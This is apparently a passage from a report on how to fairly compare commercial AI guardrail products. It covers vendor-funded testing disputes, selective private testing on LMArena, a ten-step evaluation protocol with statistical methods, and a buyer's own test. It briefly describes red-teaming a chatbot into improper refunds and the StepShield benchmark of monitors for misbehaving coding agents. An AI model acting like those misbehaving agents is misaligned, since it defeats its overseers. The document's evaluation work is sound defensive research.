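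No court ruled on whether there had been a conspiracy. The 2019 settlement ended the case against CrowdStrike. NSS Labs (2019) dropped the rest of the case that December, without giving up the right to sue again. AMTSO then demanded its legal fees, and a judge was still considering the request in April 2020, according to Law360.

CrowdStrike's experience is a good argument for letting vendors check their settings before a test. A tester can do this without revealing the attacks, and NSS Labs' complaint is a good reason to keep them secret.

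### MITRE's evaluations without a winner

MITRE, the non-profit that Palit and Woods suggested as a partner for guardrail tests, has evaluated security products since 2019. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate the methods of known attackers and record what each product detects at each step. They publish these records without ranking the products.

Vendors still claim victory. Palo Alto Networks advertises "100% technique-level detections" in the past two rounds it entered. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told buyers not to trust such claims. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only the results that suit it, using settings unrealistic for a customer, or treating the exercise as a competition. Palo Alto says it got its results without configuration changes, which addresses a different concern, that a vendor might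 adjust its product during the test.

Techzine counts 30 vendors in MITRE's evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, all of which also sell guardrails, stayed out of the 2025 round. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto gave a similar reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reported that MITRE's Clancy, who was in contact with all three companies, accepted that taking part requires a lot of resources. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* adds market conditions and investment in other areas as likely causes.

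The stated reason is credible, but these companies also had little to lose by leaving. A vendor that has twice reported 100% cannot improve on that score and might do worse next time. Palo Alto repeated its old results in the statement announcing its withdrawal, so it kept their advertising value without risking another test. CrowdStrike, despite its history with testers, was among the 11 that stayed.

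### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks chatbot models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models there. The companies could then release the version that did best, and the other scores stayed unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

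This can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus some random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* equally good versions will on average score

true score + *c* × σ

where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

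LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. They are right, but noise is also why choosing the best of many scores raises the reported result. They had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, which they said used an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper also reports the simulation's result inconsistently. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although testing more versions should produce a larger gain.

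LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as the site has room for. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. An earlier reply, in which the operators stressed that they publish only the released model's score, had disappointed the programmer Simon Willison. He objected that companies could pick their best score and quietly drop the rest.

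Both sides had something at stake. Several of the people who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had entered its own models, as they disclose. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The operators were defending their own leaderboard.

Their best defence is that new votes on the leaderboard gradually correct a lucky score. Guardrail sellers can't use it, because nobody adds new prompts to a comparison that a seller has already published. Suppose a seller tests ten versions of a filter, each of which truly catches 95% of attacks but misses different ones. On a test with 852 attacks, like DKnownAI's, each score would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points, so the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 1.1 points too high. That is nearly as much as DKnownAI Guard's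 lead over Lakera on recall. Nothing suggests that its makers tested several versions and published the best score, but a reader couldn't tell from the published totals.

### What carries over to guardrails

Selective publication is probably easier with guardrails than with drugs. Oostrom cites an estimate that a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. The patients, doctors and regulators involved also know that the trial took place. Judging by CeSIA's costs, a seller can test a filter on thousands of prompts for a few dollars, and can repeat the test every day without anyone outside the company knowing. No regulator requires the seller to keep a record of the attempts.

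The choice of settings for a rival's product may also affect results more than the choice of a rival drug's dose did in Oostrom's data. Ethical and medical limits usually keep doses within a range that doctors might prescribe, even in an unfair trial. A guardrail tester can choose any setting the product offers, even one that few customers would keep.

Some sources of bias in medical trials hardly exist in guardrail tests. Filters show no placebo effect, and testers don't have to rate subjective symptoms such as mood. Once the labels and the output mapping are fixed, counting blocks is mechanical. Repeating a guardrail test is also cheap if the tester has released the prompts, whereas repeating a drug trial means recruiting new patients.

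The size of Oostrom's effect, 49%, does not carry over to AI safety products, so a buyer cannot correct for it by cutting every seller's lead by a third. Her estimate comes from psychiatric drugs, measured on a different kind of scale, and may not fit even the antipsychotics in her own data. Her method would also be hard to copy, because it needs tests of the same two products with different funders. None of the outside tests described so far includes DKnownAI Guard or ModernGuard, so they provide no results to compare with the makers' own figures.

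An online filter can change from one week to the next, unlike a drug such as Prozac, which is the same molecule in every trial. Outsiders who reran a seller's test might therefore be testing different versions of the products, so a different winner would not prove that the seller had been biased.

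## What a fair comparison protocol would include

Even an honest tester has to choose attacks, settings, labels and measures, and each choice can favour one product. A protocol can settle most of these choices before anyone knows which product they help, though it cannot remove the tester's stake in the result.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the job and policy under test, and publish the plan and analysis beforehand | Testers choose the measure or the dataset after seeing who wins |
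| 2. Disclose funding, business ties and marketing rights | Readers mistake a paid test for an outsider's |
| 3. Include products by a written rule and list refusals | Weak products and awkward rivals vanish from the results |
| 4. Run each product at its documented default and again tuned, with equal help | The tester configures one product more carefully than the others |
| 5. Use unseen attacks and realistic harmless traffic, labelled blind by several people | Products earn points by memory, or by sharing one company's idea of harm |
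| 6. Publish the output mapping, versions and dates | A hidden conversion rule decides the ranking |
| 7. Report recall at a fixed false positive rate, plus latency and cost | A strict setting looks like a better detector |
| 8. Use paired tests and intervals | Luck looks like a lead |
| 9. Let vendors contest errors under equal rules | Set-up mistakes stand, or only the most persistent vendor gets a correction |
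| 10. Release item-level results and repeat the test | Nobody can check the scores, and old ones stay in advertisements |

### Before the test

The plan should name one job, such as detecting prompt injection in English-language customer service, and describe the policy in enough detail for a stranger to label a prompt. It should also state the main measure, the number of prompts and the rules for leaving anything out. Researchers call this preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, considers it best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In the Network's version, testers draft the results report and have colleagues review it before they connect the first model. Having the empty tables already in the draft makes it hard to switch measures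 later.

Preregistration fails if a vendor has already found out privately which set of prompts favors its filter. To prevent this, someone with no product in the comparison should write or sample the prompts after the plan is published.

The funding statement should cover earlier commissions as well as the money for the current test. It should also disclose the price of marketing rights and whether a vendor can see its score before buying them. A laboratory could reduce its incentive to run easy tests by charging every vendor the same fee before testing starts, but vendors who expect a poor score might then stay away.

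A rule for including products should produce the same list no matter who applies it. SecureIQLab has three routes into its comparison. One is for vendors with "significant market presence", for which it sets no figure, so the laboratory has a lot of discretion. Another is for innovative newcomers, and its criteria include willingness to take part, so vendors partly select themselves. A stricter rule might admit every product that appeared in a named directory on a named date, claims to detect prompt injection and is on sale. The results table would then keep a row for each qualifying product without a score, with a note of whether the vendor refused, did not reply or has a licence that forbids the test.

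### Default first, then tuned

Computer makers have argued about default and tuned settings for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium whose members include many of those makers, publishes widely used benchmarks of processor speed. Each suite contains several programs. The maker has to compile them, or translate them into instructions for its machine, and the compiler's settings affect how fast they run. SPEC requires a "base" result, for which the maker uses the same settings for all programs written in the same language. The maker may add a "peak" result, with different settings for each program.

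Base lets makers choose aggressive settings as long as they apply them uniformly, so it is not a factory default. A guardrail protocol could borrow the idea of making a restricted result compulsory and a freer one optional, with separate labels so that nobody can advertise the freer result as the restricted one. The base rule also suggests that a tuned guardrail should keep one configuration for the whole test, rather than a new one for each set of attacks, because a customer runs one configuration on all of an application's traffic.

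The tester should first run each product with its default settings and save a dated copy of the documentation that defines them. If the factory configuration differs from the vendor's recommended starting point, the tester must specify in the plan which one counts as the default. For the tuned run, every product needs the same goal, for example the highest recall that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. Each product gets the same tuning prompts, the same working time (perhaps two days) and the same access to an engineer from its vendor. The engineer may use any control that customers have, except lists of exact texts to block.

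The prompts used for tuning must be separate from those used for the final scores. The International Network calls reusing them "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage. In a guardrail comparison with 4,000 harmless prompts, that split would leave 800 to 1,200 for the final scores, which may be too few to distinguish products that perform similarly. Choosing one threshold takes fewer examples than rewriting a chatbot's instructions, so it would be better to use 1,000 prompts for tuning and 3,000 for scoring.

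A threshold chosen on 1,000 harmless prompts is still approximate. At that sample size, a 1% false positive rate means ten false alarms, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate. The tester therefore has to measure the rate again on the final prompts and publish the result, even if it misses the target.

Vendor help improves the configuration but involves an interested party in the test. Testing the default settings first limits the vendor's influence, because its engineer cannot affect those scores. The engineer should see only the tuning prompts, and the tester should publish a log of every change. Giving each vendor the same number of hours doesn't guarantee equal skill, since a large vendor can send someone who has configured the product for 100 customers. If a vendor declines to help, the tester can tune the product alone and label the result as tuned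 without vendor help. That result shows what a customer could achieve using the manual.

### Attacks, harmless traffic and labels

Several people who have not worked on any of the products should write the attacks, because one writer tends to repeat a few favourite techniques. They should try each attack on an unprotected copy of the application and record whether it works. An injection that no current model obeys may still be worth blocking under the policy, but readers will want to know how many of the attacks a product missed would have done harm.

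The harmless prompts should form two sets with separate scores. The first set should come from real traffic, used with the companies' permission and stripped of personal data. Its score estimates how often a product will flag ordinary customers' harmless prompts. The second set should contain borderline cases, such as a security trainer's question about jailbreaks. If a tester merges the two sets, the false positive rate will depend on the proportion of each.

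*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents write code, takes a similar approach. Its large test set contains 639 runs in which the agent misbehaves, 639 harmless runs on the same tasks and 6,657 other harmless runs. The matched runs show whether a monitor reacts to the misbehaviour or only to a risky-sounding task. Misbehaving runs make up 8.1% of the set. The researchers call this share realistic, but attacks probably make up a smaller share of the conversations that most customer-service chatbots handle.

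At least three people should label every prompt without knowing what any product did with it, and the tester should report how often they agreed. Raw agreement can look better than it is when most prompts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of prompts on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller calls 10% of the prompts harmful and they agree on 95%. By chance they would both say "harmless" on 81% and both say "harmful" on 1%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and κ is 0.72. In *StepShield*, four reviewers with security backgrounds marked the step where each agent went wrong, and a senior colleague settled disputes. The reviewers' κ was 0.82.

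Labelling mistakes limit what a test can measure. If one in 200 prompts labelled harmless is really an attack, a perfect guardrail will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. A tester could not use those prompts to show that a product's rate is below 0.1%. The tester can recheck the prompts that products flagged, but should mix them with unflagged ones so that the labellers cannot guess which are which. Checking only the flagged prompts would remove false alarms from the scores without finding any missed attacks.

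### From raw outputs to scores

For the default run, the fairest output mapping is usually the product's own decision to block or allow. The tester then doesn't have to choose cut-offs, whereas *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* chose a different one for each rival. If a product returns only scores, the tester can apply the cut-off in its documentation. Timeouts and error messages need a separate column, because when a guardrail fails to respond, one application might let the request through and another might stop it.

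For products that monitor agents, the protocol also needs a rule about the timing of alerts. In *StepShield*, a filter with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent misbehaved. More than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. These were false alarms, but a tester who gave one verdict per run would have counted them as correct detections because the agent misbehaved later.

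Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the simplest fair metric to report first. If a product returns a continuous score, the tester can also publish the whole ROC curve, so that a bank and a shoe shop can each look up recall at the false positive rate that suits them. If a product can only be switched on or off, the tester matches the adjustable products to its false positive rate. For example, if the fixed product flags 2.4% of harmless prompts, the tester sets the others as close as possible to 2.4% and compares recall there.

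A fair protocol would report 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, because an average can hide slow requests. If 98 of 100 requests take 0.15 seconds and two take 5 seconds, the average is only about 0.25 seconds, but the 99th percentile is 5 seconds. The protocol would also report the total cost for a given monthly volume, including any subscription or minimum purchase, because a low price per request is little help to a small company that has to buy an annual contract.

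The tester should report the product's version and the test dates beside the scores. For an online service, the tester can send the same 200 prompts at the start and end of the test. If many verdicts differ, the vendor may have changed the classifier in between. Some guardrails can also give different verdicts on the same prompt for no obvious reason, so the tester should first repeat the prompts within an hour to measure the normal variation.

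### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose one product lets through 90% of harmless prompts and another 92%. If each faces its own random sample, the number of prompts needed per product is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.92:

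*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

The DKnownAI comparison used 166 harmless prompts. By the same formula, that is enough to distinguish a true negative rate of 90% from one of about 97.4%, but not to detect a smaller difference. Confirming a recall lead like its 96.5% to 95.3% would take about 4,300 attacks per product, about five times the 852 it used.

Sending the same prompts to every product can reduce these numbers considerably. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmless prompts:

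| | B allowed | B flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A allowed | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| A flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Product A's true negative rate is 90% and product B's is 92%. A test that ignores the pairing gives a z of 1.56, and a gap this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time between two equally good products. McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts on which the products disagree. A wrongly flagged 30 of them and B wrongly flagged 10:

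z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) = 3.16

Chance would produce a split this uneven only about twice in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that B raises fewer false alarms, but its lead could be too small to matter to a buyer.

If the tester expects the products to disagree on 4% of prompts, as here, about 780 shared prompts give 80% power. The sample can be this small only because the products make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 16% of prompts, and the tester would again need about 3,200. The tester can roughly estimate the overlap with a pilot of a few hundred prompts before choosing a sample size.

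Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a large sample, even when testing only one product. If a product's true rate is 0.1%, the chance that it flags none of *n* harmless prompts is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 prompts. A product that flags none of 3,000 therefore probably has a rate below 0.1%. If it flags one, the test needs about 4,700 prompts to support the same conclusion. Even a product with a true rate of 0.05%, half that rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a false alarm.

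All of these figures assume unrelated prompts. If a tester writes ten versions of each request, the products will tend to treat the versions alike. With *m* versions per request and a correlation of *r* between the results for any two versions, the effective sample size is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If each prompt appears in ten versions and results within each family of versions have a correlation of 0.5, 3,200 prompts provide about as much information as 580 independent ones. Paired tests have the same problem. The tester should treat each family as one unit, for example by repeatedly drawing whole families at random to calculate the confidence interval.

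NIST AI 800-3, the US standards institute's 2026 report on statistical methods for evaluations, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions it hasn't been tested on. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they depend on which questions the tester happened to draw. Guardrail buyers need the second figure, since real attackers will use prompts that weren't in the test.

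Comparing more products also increases the risk of declaring a winner by chance. Ten products make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would wrongly declare about two winners on average. The plan can name a few main comparisons or require stronger evidence for each pair. For example, dividing 5% by 45 gives a threshold of about 0.1% per pair. B's lead over A in the invented example would miss that threshold, since the probability of a lead at least that large would be about 0.2% if the two products were equally good.

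### Disputes and publication

Because vendors mainly report the mistakes that lower their scores, the tester should pair every label a vendor challenges with a randomly chosen unchallenged label, and send both to reviewers who don't know which is which. If the reviewers overturn a label, the tester should change it for every product. SecureIQLab promises the same for scoring adjustments in its own test. Publishing the scores before and after the disputes would show how much the process helped each vendor.

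Releasing all the data lets outsiders find errors, but it also lets vendors train on the test. SPEC, whose benchmark programs are available to every computer maker, has had a similar problem. In 2024 it ruled against more than 2,000 published results because an Intel compiler included an optimisation that relied on prior knowledge of one of the programs.

In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests AI models on data the models were not given beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, so it does not cover guardrails. Hiding the data works less well for an online guardrail, because the vendor's servers receive every prompt during the test. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the prompts, but the tester would find it hard to check that the vendor complied.

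As a compromise, the tester could publish a file with one row per prompt but leave out the prompt text. Each row would hold an identifier, the type of attack or request, every labeller's vote, and each product's raw output and verdict. Outsiders could then run McNemar's test, try another mapping or recalculate precision for a different share of attacks. They could not check the labels, so an auditor acceptable to the vendors would have to read a sample of the prompts. The tester could release the full text once it stops using those prompts.

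Each new round of testing needs new attacks, along with some old ones to check whether the product has changed. Laboratories that sell marketing rights could also make the licence expire, perhaps after six months, so that vendors stop advertising scores for software they have since replaced.

### How this compares with NIST's guidance

NIST's closest guidance is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published a later version. The draft's three main sections cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the draft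 recommends confidence intervals and carefully qualified claims.

Much of the ten-step protocol matches this advice. The International Network's guidance, which builds on AI 800-2, also recommends that testers define what they are measuring, calculate the sample size, record versions and settings, and keep full logs. It allows testers to adapt prompts and settings to each model to see its best performance, but they should always apply the same scoring criteria. For guardrails, that supports tuning each product separately while using one set of labels for all of them.

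The main gap in AI 800-2 is that it deals with language models and agents, not the competing guardrail products that screen their traffic. One accuracy score is often enough for a question-answering benchmark, but not for a guardrail comparison. The Network explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, even automated ones, as well as writing new tests and interpreting results.

None of the draft's three main sections is about commercial interests, and the Network's guidance has no rules on funding, marketing rights, the choice of competing products or vendors' appeals. That is understandable in technical advice for people who evaluate models, but these are the areas where a seller's interest can most easily influence a guardrail comparison. AMTSO's standard for security tests covers several of them, so a guardrail tester would benefit from combining it with the technical advice.

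NIST wrote its draft AI 800-2 primarily for technical staff, though it says that anyone who uses evaluation reports can benefit. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, asked NIST to consider non-technical readers and uses such as certification in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Many people will see a guardrail's score as a single percentage on a sales page, without the uncertainty interval or the qualifications.

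NIST has said that it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.)

### Cost against coverage

Testing ten products at two settings each, on 3,200 harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks, takes 84,000 requests. If three people each spend half a minute labelling each of the 4,200 prompts, labelling takes 105 hours of work. Two days of tuning per product adds 160 hours. These totals exclude the time needed to write the attacks and settle disputes with vendors.

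Covering four jobs in three languages would increase the labelling time to 1,260 hours. A tester with a fixed budget could instead spread the original 4,200 prompts over the 12 combinations, but each would have only about 267 harmless prompts and 83 attacks. With so few attacks, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of more than six percentage points. It would be better to test one job in one language properly and move on to another combination in the next round.

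The International Network considers it an open question which practices testers with little money should put first. Publishing the plan, disclosing ties, stating the mapping and releasing the verdicts cost almost nothing. A small laboratory could do all four and save money by testing fewer products, provided it chose them by rule. Sellers could also take these four steps now, which would make their comparisons much easier to check even if they still wrote their own attacks.

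### A buyer's own test

No protocol can produce a score that fits every customer, because companies have different policies and online services keep changing. Results also depend on the application around the guardrail, including its model, instructions, tools and users. A buyer can deal with much of this by running a small test on its own traffic. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for organisations that build their own evaluations. A company with one chatbot and two candidate products can start with something simpler, though.

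The company first checks that both licences allow a private test and that its privacy rules allow it to send customer messages to the vendors. It then draws 3,000 recent requests at random, with the retrieved documents and the model's answers, and runs both products on them without blocking anything. Suppose product A flags 15 requests and product B flags 60. Staff mix these with about 225 requests that neither product flagged and label them all without seeing the products' verdicts. Labelling 300 requests at a minute each takes five hours.

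If all the flagged requests are harmless, the false positive rates are about 0.5% and 2%. The sample can't measure recall, though. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the 3,000 requests include only about three attacks, and the staff could easily miss them.

To measure recall, the company needs to collect attacks on a test copy of its application that holds no real customer data. Its security staff, or a hired tester, try to make the chatbot do things that would hurt the company, such as issuing an improper refund. They keep only the attacks that succeed without a guardrail, because the model already stops the others. With 200 successful attacks of varied kinds, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With 50, the margin is about 13 points, but the test can still expose a product that misses most of the attacks.

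Suppose A catches 70% of these attacks and B catches 85%. In 100,000 real requests with 100 attacks, B would stop 15 more attacks than A and raise about 1,500 more false alarms, or 100 for each extra attack stopped. The company should prefer B only if a missed attack costs it more than 100 times as much as a false alarm. If it doesn't know how often it is attacked, it can repeat the calculation with ten attacks, which gives about 1,000 more false alarms for each extra attack stopped, and with 1,000 attacks, which gives about ten.

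Before settling on A, the company should test whether a less sensitive setting brings B's false alarms down to A's level, and how much recall B keeps at that setting. It should choose the setting using half of the requests and attacks, and check it on the other half. After buying, it can run the same attacks and a few hundred harmless requests through the product every month. If the verdicts change noticeably even though the company hasn't changed its settings, the vendor has probably updated the classifier, and the threshold may need adjusting again.
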